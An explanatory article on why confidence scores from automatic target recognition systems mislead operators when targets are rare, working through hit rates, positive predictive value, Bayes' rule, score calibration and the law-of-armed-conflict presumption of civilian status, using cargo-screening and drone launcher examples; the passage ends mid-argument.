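# Base rates and positive predictive value in reading target recognition confidence

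## What the system reports and what the operator needs to know

Automatic target recognition software finds and labels objects of military interest in sensor data, such as a tank in a satellite image, a boat on a radar picture, or a person carrying a weapon in drone video. It usually gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 for "tank" does not necessarily mean there is a 95% probability that the object is an enemy tank, though someone reading it on a screen can easily take it that way. That probability depends partly on a fact from outside the image, the share of real targets among all the things the sensor has covered. Statisticians call this share the prevalence, or base rate. When it is low, most of the alarms from a system with an excellent test record can be false.

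### From scan to alarm

*Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook on target recognition, describes a basic design with two parts, a prescreener that picks out anomalies in the image and a classifier that follows it. Each object or person the prescreener picks out is called a contact, whether or not it turns out to be a target. The classifier scores every contact, and those that score above a threshold are called alarms and shown to the operator as suspected targets.

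Imaging radar has traditionally had a discrimination stage between prescreening and classification. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) traces this classic layout to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. Prescreening discards the parts of a large scene that plainly hold nothing of interest, discrimination separates real targets from natural clutter that resembles them on radar, and classification identifies the kind of vehicle, ship or aircraft that remains.

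The operator sees little of this. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the US military's main targeting software. Its computer-vision models find and label potential targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. The user can select a target and compare the available weapons without leaving the program. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts an evening in 2020 at Fort Liberty, an army base in North Carolina, when software scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and a message went to a rocket launcher. Confirming can become a habit, as it did for an artillery targeter whom the journalist Katrina Manson describes in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets*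 (2026). He or she began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

The operator also has less information than the machine had. In the textbook's example, the recogniser processes 14-bit images at 120 frames per second while the human watches 8-bit video at 30. A classifier may score every class on its list (tank, truck, armoured personnel carrier), but sometimes it reports only the highest score.

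The software assigns each object what the textbook calls a "degree of targetness", and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it reports a target. A lower threshold catches more of the real targets but lets through more false alarms. The right setting also differs between detectors, because their scores run on different scales. *SAFARI* (2026), a paper on a robot that inspects hazardous sites, describes a detector that gives less than 0.6 even to objects in plain view and good light, so its developers set the threshold at 0.12. A score of 0.5 is strong on that robot but might be too low to be displayed on another system.

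### Detecting, classifying, identifying

Detection means finding that something at a spot may be a target. Classification means putting it in a category, such as "tank". Identification means determining the exact model or even the individual vehicle. The boundaries between these terms are not fixed. Zhou and colleagues note that "detection" in the older radar literature often meant prescreening alone but has since come to include discrimination. The textbook advises every programme to define its own levels. One American programme, Dismount Identification Friend or Foe, counted people on foot as "identified" once the software had established that they were carrying large weapons and not lumber or farm tools.

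None of these steps necessarily establishes that a contact is hostile. The textbook gives the example of the T-72, a tank that both an enemy and a NATO member may own, so a system can label a T-72 correctly even though the tank is friendly. It also describes a civilian truck of the same make as a military one. Each test needs its own rule for whether finding that truck counts as a correct detection or a false alarm, so a system can get credit in a test for finding a truck that poses no threat.

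The difference between what the system reports and what the operator needs to know can be fatal. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, revisits the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two of the three men inside. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press; the US military rejected his claim. The software was right that there was a vehicle, but detecting it could not establish whether the men inside were fighters.

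### The four outcomes

Once a threshold is set, each contact has one of four outcomes. If the contact is a true target, the system either raises an alarm (a hit) or does not (a miss). If it is not a target, the system either raises an alarm (a false alarm) or does not (a correct rejection).

Shelley Cazares, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, wrote *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2015) for officials who manage the purchase of detection systems for the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Her example is a hypothetical system that screens air cargo for explosives. Staff search every item that raises an alarm and load everything else straight onto the aircraft. In the test, 10,100 items pass through the system, and 100 of them contain a threat.

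| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat inside | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| No threat | 500 false alarms | 9,500 correct rejections | 10,000 |
| Total | 590 | 9,510 | 10,100 |

Five measures follow from these counts.

- The **hit rate** is the share of true targets that raise an alarm: 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%. Engineers call it the probability of detection and write Pd. In medicine it is sensitivity, and in information retrieval it is recall.
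- The **false alarm probability** is the share of non-targets that raise an alarm: 500 / (500 + 9,500) = 5%. Engineers write Pfa.
- The **prevalence** is the share of true targets among all the contacts examined: 100 / 10,100, or about 1%. It has nothing to do with the machine and would be the same if nobody had switched it on.
- The **positive predictive value** is the share of alarms that are true targets: 90 / (90 + 500) = 15%. Another name for it is precision.
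- The **negative predictive value** is the share of contacts without an alarm that are truly not targets: 9,500 / (9,500 + 10), which is 99.9%.

### Two questions about the same machine

Cazares sorts these measures by who cares about them. The developer wants to know the hit rate, which is the share of items containing a threat that the system caught, and the false alarm probability, which is the share of harmless items it wrongly flagged. At 90% and 5%, both look good. The operator wants to know how many of the alarms are true, which here is 15%.

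In a test, somebody knows which boxes hold a threat, so the tester can check what the machine reported for each one. An operator starts with an alarm and has to work out whether there is a threat. The textbook calls measures that divide by the number of real targets "truth-normalized" and the one that divides by the number of reports "report-normalized". Dividing the 90 hits by the 100 real targets gives the hit rate, and dividing them by the 590 reports gives the positive predictive value.

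That larger denominator comes mostly from the harmless cargo. The machine flags 5% of the 10,000 harmless items, which yields 500 false alarms, and 90% of the 100 threats, which yields 90 hits. If the same machine screened 100 threats and 100 harmless items, it would produce about 90 hits and 5 false alarms, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be true. With Cazares's original mix, the false alarm probability would have to drop from 5% to 0.9% just to bring the number of false alarms down to the number of hits. She concludes that when threats are extremely rare, a high positive predictive value requires a false alarm probability of approximately zero.

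Medical statisticians had made the point long before. Altman and Bland (1994) warned doctors in the *British Medical Journal* series *Statistics Notes* that sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears) do not show how likely a positive result is to be right. In their example, a study of liver scans, 75% of the patients had an abnormal liver and 88% of the abnormal scans were correct. If the same scan were used where only 25% of patients had the condition, only 45% of abnormal scans would be correct. Bayes' rule is the formula that links these quantities.

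A screener with a positive predictive value of 15% can still be useful. An alarm raises the chance that a box contains a threat from about 1% to about 15%, and staff can find 90 of the 100 threats by opening 590 boxes instead of all 10,100. Cazares advises against dismissing such a system and suggests using its alarms to cue a second, better one. But in her example, a false alarm leads only to a needless search. If the response to an alarm were a missile, the 500 false alarms would be the most important number in the table.

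The negative predictive value also depends on the base rate. It is 99.9%, but 99% of the cargo was harmless before anyone scanned it, so most of that figure comes from the rarity of threats rather than the quality of the machine. Cazares writes that without an alarm the operator "could rest assured" that a threat was highly unlikely, but ten threats still reach the aircraft. She acknowledges that whether this is tolerable depends on the mission.

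### When nobody can count the non-targets

Cargo is easy to count because it arrives in separate boxes. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017), the journal version of the same paper, contrasts it with a sensor that searches the road ahead of a convoy for buried bombs. Hits, misses and false alarms can still be counted there, but correct rejections cannot, because the number of places with no bomb and no alarm depends on whether a "place" is ten metres long or one centimetre. The false alarm probability and negative predictive value of such a system therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of unit.

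Testers then usually count false alarms per kilometre, per square kilometre or per hour. This is a false alarm density, though both Cazares and the textbook call it the "false alarm rate". Cazares finds that defence and homeland security documents sometimes use that term interchangeably with the false alarm probability, and even with the positive predictive value. Counting false alarms can also be ambiguous. In video, one rock could set off 30 false alarms per second, according to the textbook, and somebody has to decide whether that is one error or 30. To verify a density as low as 0.001 per square kilometre, testers would have to establish what was really on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

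Calculating the positive predictive value avoids the counting problem because it only requires checking what each alarm turned out to be. Operators also develop a feel for this value over weeks of use, sometimes with bad results. Cazares recalls an American warship off Bahrain in 1987 whose crew had silenced the audible alarm of a radar-tracking system because its frequent beeps were a nuisance. When the system flashed a warning of an incoming Iraqi jet, the radar operator was looking away, and 37 sailors died.

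### The misreading

Operators who have heard too many false alarms may trust the next one too little. They trust an alarm too much when they mistake the system's reported confidence for the probability that the identification is correct.

The operator wants the probability that a contact is hostile given that the system has raised an alarm for it, written P(hostile | alarm). Over many alarms, this equals the positive predictive value, provided that "true target" means a hostile contact and not merely a vehicle of the right shape. The hit rate is P(alarm | hostile), the probability that the system raises an alarm given that the contact is hostile. The two are easy to confuse because "the system is right about 90% of threats" and "90% of the threats it reports are right" sound like the same claim. In the cargo example, the system detects 90% of threats, but only 15% of the threats it reports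 are real.

The confidence score is even easier to mistake for the answer, because it appears beside the contact. Some product documentation encourages this mistake. IBM's *Confidence score*, a help page for visual inspection software, says that a score of 0.75 means a confidence of 75% that the object is correctly identified. Ultralytics' *Confidence*, a glossary entry from a company that makes object detectors, more carefully describes the score as an estimate of how likely it is that a particular box contains an object of a particular class. Even on that reading, the score doesn't indicate whose side the object is on. Calibration is a separate question, which concerns whether 75% of the contacts scored 0.75 are labelled correctly.

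Engineers have often wanted the score to be a real probability. *Practical measures of confidence for acoustic identification of ground vehicles* (2005), from Sandia National Laboratories, defines confidence as a measure of the probability that a detected vehicle belongs to a particular target class. It adds that the class of non-targets, which the calculation must account for, is often hard to characterise. The textbook notes that people in the field use "confidence" colloquially to refer to scores.

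Suppose the cargo screener printed 0.95 beside each of its 590 alarms. Searches would find 90 threats, but a handler who took 0.95 for the chance of a threat would expect about 560, and one who used the hit rate instead would expect 531.

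## Why most high-confidence detections can be false

In the cargo example, harmless boxes outnumbered threats by 100 to 1. The ratio can be far higher in a search over open country. The case below and its numbers are invented.

A drone's software examines 20,000 vehicles in a region. Twenty of them are mobile missile launchers, and the other 19,980 are lorries, buses, tractors and cars. The software raises an alarm whenever it gives a vehicle a confidence score of 0.9 or more for "launcher". At that threshold, its hit rate is 80% and its false alarm probability is 0.5%.

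### Counting the alarms

The software detects 16 of the 20 launchers (80%) and falsely flags about 100 of the 19,980 other vehicles (0.5%). The operator sees about 116 alarms, all with scores of at least 0.9, and 16 of them are launchers. The positive predictive value is 16 / 116, or about 14%.

As with the cargo, the trouble comes from the number of non-targets, here 999 for every launcher.

Now suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 vehicles are launchers and the software stays the same. It correctly flags 1,600 launchers and raises false alarms on 90 of the 18,000 other vehicles (0.5%), so about 95% of the alarms are real. An operator who moved from this region to the first one would see the same labels and the same range of scores on the screen, with no sign that most of the alarms were now false.

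### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule does the same calculation with proportions instead of counts:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × prevalence) / (hit rate × prevalence + false alarm probability × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all contacts that are targets and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are non-targets and raise an alarm, giving the total share of contacts that raise one. With 20 launchers, the prevalence is 0.001, so the numerator is 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 and the denominator is 0.0008 + 0.005 × 0.999 = 0.0058. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives 14% again.

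The formula can be used to apply test results to a different mix of targets and non-targets. Cazares suggests doing this inexpensively by running the test with threats in half of the items, measuring the hit rate and false alarm probability, and then putting the prevalence expected in the field into the formula. In such a test, 99.4% of the launcher software's alarms would be correct, compared with 14% over the region with 20 launchers. The conversion assumes that both rates stay the same outside the test, which requires the test's non-targets to resemble those in the field.

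### The same rule in odds

Bayes' rule is simpler when written in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With 20 launchers and 19,980 other vehicles, the odds that a contact is a launcher before any alarm (the prior odds) are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the hit rate divided by the false alarm probability, 0.8 / 0.005 = 160, so an alarm is 160 times as probable from a launcher as from another vehicle. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 160 to 999, or roughly 1 to 6, which is a probability of about 14%. With 2,000 launchers, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of almost 18 to 1.

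A likelihood ratio of 160 does not by itself make a detection probably correct. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, a mathematical study of systems that screen whole populations for suspects, Pollanen (2025) warns analysts against concluding that a flagged person is probably a target just because the false alarm probability is tiny or the likelihood ratio is large. Statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. A quick check is to compare the prevalence with the false alarm probability. Most alarms are false if the prevalence is much smaller, as in the launcher example, where the prevalence is 0.1% and the false alarm probability is 0.5%.

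Strong enough evidence can still make a detection reliable when the target is rare. Pollanen puts the probability of a chance match in standard DNA profiling at around one in a trillion or lower. If a database of a million people contains one culprit, the prior odds are about a million to one against any given person, and a match changes them to about a million to one in favour. A DNA match is several billion times stronger as evidence than the launcher alarm.

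### What a 90% predictive value would take

If the commander wants nine out of ten alarms to be launchers, the posterior odds must be 9 to 1. With prior odds of 1 to 999, that requires a likelihood ratio of 9 × 999, or about 9,000, but the software's likelihood ratio is 160.

If the hit rate stays at 80%, the false alarm probability has to fall from 0.5% to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 non-targets. That allows fewer than two false alarms in the entire scan, compared with 100 now. Improving the hit rate barely helps, because software that detected all 20 launchers and still produced 100 false alarms would have a predictive value of only 17%.

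It would also be hard to prove that a system was this good. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, testers would have to run about 34,000 non-targets through it without a false alarm to claim, with 95% confidence, that its false alarm rate was low enough.

The same requirement can be turned into a limit on how much the drone may scan. If the number of true targets is fixed, Pollanen shows that the predictive value stays at or above a chosen level *a* as long as the number of non-targets does not exceed

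(1 − *a*) × targets × hit rate / (*a* × false alarm probability)

With 20 launchers, the drone can examine about 355 other vehicles before the predictive value falls below 90%. It examined 19,980. If it searched a wider area and examined 200,000 vehicles without finding any more launchers, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms for the same 16 hits, and the predictive value would drop below 2%. If the number of launchers grew in proportion to the number of other vehicles, the predictive value would not fall, because the prevalence would stay the same.

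### Raising the threshold

Showing the operator only the highest scores often raises predictive value, but it also causes more misses. Cazares notes that engineers can plot this trade-off between predictive value and hit rate as a precision–recall curve. A higher threshold raises predictive value only if it removes a larger share of the non-targets than of the targets, so that the likelihood ratio of the remaining alarms goes up.

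In one version of the launcher example, the false alarms come from chance effects of shadow and angle, and few of them score much above 0.9. In another version, 60 of the 100 false alarms are crane lorries with the same length and axles as a launcher and a long boom where the missile would be. The software cannot distinguish these lorries from launchers, so a threshold that removes a quarter of the launchers also removes a quarter of the crane lorries.

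| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms, no look-alikes | Predictive value, no look-alikes | False alarms, with look-alikes | Predictive value, with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 16 | 4 | 100 | 14% | 100 | 14% |
| 0.97 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 55% | 49 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 89% | 30 | 21% |

Without look-alikes, the strictest threshold brings the predictive value close to 90%, but the software then misses 12 of the 20 launchers. With look-alikes, the software misses just as many launchers at that threshold, and almost four in five alarms are still false. The predictive value cannot rise above 21% in that case, because even after all the other false alarms have gone, the ratio of 16 launchers to 60 crane lorries among the alarms stays the same at any threshold.

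Raising the confidence threshold could lower the predictive value. If the launchers sit under camouflage netting while the crane lorries stand in the open, the lorries may get higher scores. If the higher threshold kept 4 launchers and 50 crane lorries, the predictive value would be 7%.

Pollanen models both cases mathematically. His model flags anyone who matches at least a set number of suspicious attributes, such as having been near certain places. With 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person matches 0.5% of the time, even a threshold of 15 matches flags about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. As the threshold rises, innocent matches eventually become rare faster than true ones, and the predictive value approaches 100%. But the number of alarms also approaches zero, so he regards that limit as mainly of theoretical interest. Over the middle range of thresholds, where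 the system still catches a useful share of targets, the predictive value may level off or dip.

That result depends on every innocent person having the same chance of matching an attribute. Pollanen also considers a city where the chances differ. Two neighbourhoods have 100,000 innocent residents each, but heavier surveillance makes people in one of them four times as likely to match any given attribute. With 100 attributes and a threshold of three matches, the lightly watched neighbourhood gets about 1,400 false alerts and the heavily watched one about 32,300, or 23 times as many. On the same assumptions, raising the threshold to six pushes the ratio past 1,000. The total number of false alerts falls, but almost all the people still flagged come from the group that most resembles the profile, much as crane lorries came to make up most of the launcher alarms.

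His evidence from real data is weaker. He had no operational surveillance data to check the model against, since such data are usually secret or proprietary, so he used public census records instead. In those records, a subgroup that made up 2% of the people produced 17% of the false alerts at a threshold of eight. A test of a target recognition system should measure how quickly the numbers of targets and non-targets each fall toward the top of the score range, in the kind of terrain and traffic where the system will work. This is difficult when targets are rare, because a test may include only a handful of them.

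### What a low predictive value rules out

Like the cargo screener, the launcher software is still useful for deciding where to look. An alarm raises the chance that a vehicle is a launcher from one in 1,000 to about one in seven, which is a good reason to zoom in, bring the drone round for another angle or use a second sensor.

A predictive value of 14% is too low to treat an alarm as an identification. An operator who reported all 116 contacts as launchers would be wrong about 100 of them. If the operator knows only that a contact passed the threshold, the best estimate of the chance that it is a launcher is still one in seven, however convincing the label on the screen looks.

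### How probable is probable enough?

The probability an operator needs before acting depends on what the action costs if the alarm is false. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is a target. Let *B* be the benefit of acting, compared with holding back, when it is a target, and let *C* be the harm of acting, compared with holding back, when it is not. On average, acting does more good than harm if

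*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Rearranging this gives a rule to act when *p* is greater than the threshold *C* / (*B* + *C*), or equivalently when the odds that the contact is a target exceed *C* / *B*.

Suppose a second look takes a few minutes of drone time, counted as 1 unit, and finding a launcher is worth 100 units. The action threshold is then 1 / 101, or about 1%. An alarm with a 14% chance of being a launcher is well above that threshold, so every such alarm is worth checking. A vehicle picked at random has only a 0.1% chance of being a launcher, which is too low to justify a check.

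Suppose that destroying the wrong vehicle and killing the people in it counts as nine times as bad as letting a launcher go. A strike would then require a 90% probability that the target is a launcher. If the two errors counted equally, the threshold would be 50%, still far above the 14% that the alarm supports. A strike at 14% would make sense only to someone who thought a missed launcher was more than six times as bad as a strike on the wrong vehicle, and who would accept destroying about 100 wrong vehicles to destroy 16 launchers. A commander who expected a launcher to fire on a city within minutes might argue that. The formula can't show that this valuation is wrong, but the commander has to state the valuation to use the formula. In most other situations a second look would still be better, since it can prevent most of the mistaken strikes with only a few minutes' delay.

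Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set up the same decision for an autonomous weapon whose human operator either engages a contact or aborts. To justify engaging, the likelihood ratio of the operator's evidence must exceed the prior odds against a target multiplied by *C* / *B*. Once the machine has raised an alarm, the operator replaces the prevalence with the positive predictive value, and so needs less further evidence. With *C* / *B* at nine to one, as above, a strike on one of the launchers requires a likelihood ratio of about 9,000 before the alarm and about 56 after it. The second look must therefore reveal something about 56 times as probable in a launcher as in the other vehicles that set off the alarm. A boom of the right length would not meet that threshold if half of those vehicles were crane lorries.

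The worked example in their paper is much more permissive. One contact in five is a target. Wrongly engaging a non-target is treated as two-thirds as bad as missing a target, which puts the action threshold at 40%. These numbers illustrate the model and do not describe a real weapon. Even at this threshold, a launcher alarm with a 14% chance of being correct would not justify firing.

The model also assumes a rational operator who knows the prevalence and the machine's error rates. Douer and Meyer point out that designers and operators may value the outcomes differently, in which case they will want different thresholds. A threshold of 0.9 in the software may therefore reflect the values a designer assigned to the outcomes for a different purpose, and the operator may have no way to find out what those values were.

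### Doubt in the law of armed conflict

Armed forces also have legal duties when they are unsure what they are looking at. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires them to consider a person a civilian "in case of doubt". A separate rule requires them to presume, if there is doubt, that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are not in military use.

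These rules do not fit the launcher example neatly. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, argue that the presumption for objects does not cover means of transport, because vehicles are not ordinarily devoted solely to civilian purposes. On that reading, the treaty does not require a lorry to be presumed civilian when its status is in doubt, but the rule on persons still applies to the driver.

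In July 2023, the US Defense Department revised its *Law of War Manual*, which now instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. The department had previously rejected any presumption of civilian status in the manual, on the ground that it would demand more certainty than war allows. It had also been concerned that enemies would exploit the presumption by mixing with civilians. Caroline Krass, the department's general counsel, announced the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. She wrote that a new section covers the duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets, and that commanders may still make timely decisions on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

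It is arguable whether a launcher alarm "indicates" a military objective. The alarm multiplies the odds that the vehicle is a launcher by 160, yet the vehicle is still probably something else. The alarm might be enough to displace the presumption if "indicates" means only that some evidence points towards a military objective, but it falls well short if the evidence must make a military objective likely. A footnote in the manual says that the presumption does not subject combat to "complex rules of evidence" like those used in court, so the text contains no standard of proof that would settle this.

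Other formulations are no more exact, and none sets a percentage. The United Kingdom limits its presumption to cases of "substantial doubt". A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, which Nasu and Watts quote, allows an attack on a normally civilian object in a doubtful case if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that it has become a military objective. The commander has to judge from all the information reasonably available, which could well include the knowledge that launchers are rare in the area. Norway's manual comes closest to the calculation of harms, because it weighs the degree of doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not carrying it out.

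The missing number hardly matters for the 14% alarm. Most such contacts are not launchers, so there is plainly doubt, and a second look is a feasible way to verify if the drone can take one. The region with 2,000 launchers is a harder case. There, 95% of the alarms are real, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a single alarm leaves doubt in the legal sense. A commander who struck all 1,690 contacts would still hit 90 vehicles that were not launchers.

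## What a confidence score of 0.95 means

The one-in-seven chance for a launcher alarm is an average over all the alarms. The screen usually shows a score too, and a contact scored 0.999 is normally better evidence than one scored 0.91. How much the score adds depends on what kind of number it is. A 0.95 beside the word "launcher" could be any of these:

- **A raw network output.** The software computed 0.95 from the pixels, and nobody has checked how often such contacts turn out to be launchers.
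- **A calibrated probability on the test set.** Of the test contacts that scored 0.95, 95% were launchers.
- **A calibrated probability in the field.** Of the contacts that score 0.95 in this region, 95% are launchers.
- **The probability that the contact is hostile.** Of the contacts that score 0.95 in this region, 95% are launchers that belong to the enemy.

### How a network produces the score

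A neural network that sorts images into classes computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The higher the logit, the better the image matches the class. The softmax function then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. If a vehicle gets logits of 5 for "launcher", 2 for "lorry" and −1 for "bus", softmax gives about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, and the software reports "launcher, 0.95".

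These numbers look like probabilities, but softmax turns any logits, even those of an untrained network, into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It uses only the differences between the logits, so an object that matches none of the three classes and gets logits of −5, −8 and −11 is also labeled "launcher, 0.95".

Object detectors output a set of boxes, each with a label and a score. Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, simulate a gun turret aimed by such a detector. They describe the score as a level of confidence that the object is a relevant target and that it lies within the box, so one number covers two claims. Many detectors also score each class separately, so those scores need not add up to 1. A detector gives no score where it draws no box, and *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points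 out that detectors offer no probability that a region is unoccupied.

Raw scores tend to be too high. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an influential study by Guo and colleagues, which concluded that deep networks are systematically overconfident. One reason is that the usual training method keeps rewarding a higher score for the right label even after the network already picks it.

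### Checking scores against outcomes

To check calibration, testers run the system on contacts whose identity they already know, group the contacts by score, and work out what share of each group the system labelled correctly. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score in the group. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident one lie below it.

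The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). For each group, testers take the gap between the average score and the share correct, and then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (contacts in group / all contacts) × |share correct − average score|

For example, 900 contacts have an average score of 0.98 and 97% are correct, while another 100 have an average score of 0.70 and 50% are correct. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.20, and the ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. The ECE is low even though the smaller group is wrong 50% of the time, when its scores imply 30%. Some testers therefore also report the largest gap, called the maximum calibration error. Others use groups with equal numbers of contacts because, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains, a well-trained network leaves the low-score groups almost empty.

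The ECE usually pools all the labels, which can hide poor calibration on the label the operator cares about. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes a classifier that is calibrated for its winning label from one that is calibrated for every class. If 1,000 contacts score 0.95 and 950 of the labels are right, the winning label is calibrated at that score. But those contacts could be 980 labelled "lorry", of which 940 are right, and 20 labelled "launcher", of which only 10 are right.

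For a detector, testers also have to decide what "correct" means. They usually require the predicted box to have an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true one, where overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, show that this rule works badly for people seen from a drone. If a person is 4 pixels wide and 12 tall, a box that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically has an overlap of 0.30 and counts as an error, even though it is on the person. The data are from HIT-UAV, a public set of infrared images taken from 60 to 130 metres up. Among detections that failed the overlap rule and had no other labelled person competing for the box, 83.8% passed a test based on the distance between the boxes. An operator who wants to know whether somebody is there would probably prefer the distance test.

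### Repairing the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. Engineers divide every logit by the same number, the temperature, which they choose so that the scores fit the outcomes on labelled images kept out of training. At a temperature of 2, the logits 5, 2 and −1 become 2.5, 1 and −0.5, and the launcher's score falls from 0.95 to 0.79. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted labels do not change. Platt scaling and isotonic regression instead fit a curve that converts each score into the share of correct answers seen at that score.

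In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Kim (2025) tested three networks on MSTAR, a standard set of radar images showing ten types of ground vehicle.

| Network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| AConvNet | 0.183 | 0.169 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Temperature scaling reduced AConvNet's calibration error a little, barely changed ResNet-18's and doubled ConvNet's. ConvNet had labelled every image in the held-out set correctly, so there were no mistakes to use in fitting the temperature. The fitted temperature was 0.03, which pushed the scores even closer to 1, although the network got about 2% of the test images wrong. Before scaling, ConvNet's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.011, even though confidence and accuracy differed by 0.66 in one group of scores.

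AConvNet's result is more worrying for anyone deploying such a system. Its test accuracy dropped from 93% to 76% in the last round of training, while its accuracy on the training and held-out images stayed nearly perfect. Lee and Kim compare this with real deployment, where nobody has the test labels, so the developer would see only the nearly perfect figures.

Results on infrared images are mixed too. Zhang and colleagues found that the ECE of their person detector rose from about 0.05 to 0.142 when they gave it true temperature differences between each person and the background. Temperature scaling removed most of the error that came from absolute temperatures, but not the part that came from matching each person with the right background. On HIT-UAV, Zhang and Su report average errors of 0.065 to 0.069, depending on how clearly people stood out. They compare each detection's score with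 how well its box fits, so their figures are not directly comparable with an ordinary ECE. When they added a standard calibration term to training, the errors rose to between 0.068 and 0.076, because the term penalised well-placed boxes on tiny people.

A detector's low average calibration error may also be a poor guide to the calibration of the scores that reach an operator. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that most detections have scores near zero, and these dominate the ECE. In the HIT-UAV images with the least contrast, 78.6% of detections were false, and many of these had low scores, which reduced the average error.

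None of these tests shows what a score means where targets are rare. Every MSTAR image contains one of the ten vehicles, so the test has no tractors, sheds or empty fields that the network could misclassify as tanks.

### The same score where targets are rare

If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test of 10,000 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles, and 1,000 of these contacts score 0.95, then 950 of those 1,000 are launchers. So 9.5% of the launchers and 0.5% of the other vehicles get this score.

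Now the classifier is used in the region with 20 launchers and 19,980 other vehicles. If each kind of vehicle gets this score as often as before, about two launchers and 100 other vehicles will score 0.95. The chance that one of these contacts is a launcher is about 2%, even though the software is working properly.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe the general problem. A classifier's probabilities depend on the mix of classes in its training data, and they are not valid where the mix is different. The correction is Bayes' rule in odds again, with the old base rate taken out and the new one put in:

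corrected odds = odds of the score × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 1 in the test and are 1 to 999 in the region, so the corrected odds are 19 to 999, a probability of 1.9%.

| Score, calibrated on a half-and-half test | Odds | Probability where 1 contact in 1,000 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 1.9% |
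| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 91% |

With more than two classes, the procedure multiplies each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Almost all the useful differences between scores lie above 0.99. A display that rounds to two decimals shows every score from 0.995 up as 1.00, when the corrected probability could be anything from 17% to nearly 100%.

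This also makes the correction sensitive to small calibration errors. If only 99% of the test contacts scored 0.999 were really targets, the corrected probability is 9% instead of 50%. That calibration error, 0.009, is smaller than the average error of the best network in Lee and Kim's table. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms, testers would need about 30,000 contacts scored 0.9999, all of them targets, to claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.99% of such contacts are targets. The whole MSTAR test set has 3,502 images. A corrected figure of 2% for a score of 0.95 is therefore much easier to defend than one of 91% for a score of 0.9999.

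Developers still have a good reason to use balanced sets. At one launcher per 1,000 vehicles, they would have to collect a million images to get 1,000 launchers. One way to account for the base rate in the field is to change the mix in the training data. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to choose the proportion of non-targets so that an ordinary learning method makes the best decisions when a miss is worse than a false alarm, or the reverse. But he also argued that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce. Correcting the classifier's output is simpler, and an engineer can do it again whenever the system moves to a new area.

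### Does a calibrated score already contain the base rate?

An engineer might object that this correction counts the base rate twice. A calibrated score is a probability given everything in the image, so it already includes how common the target is.

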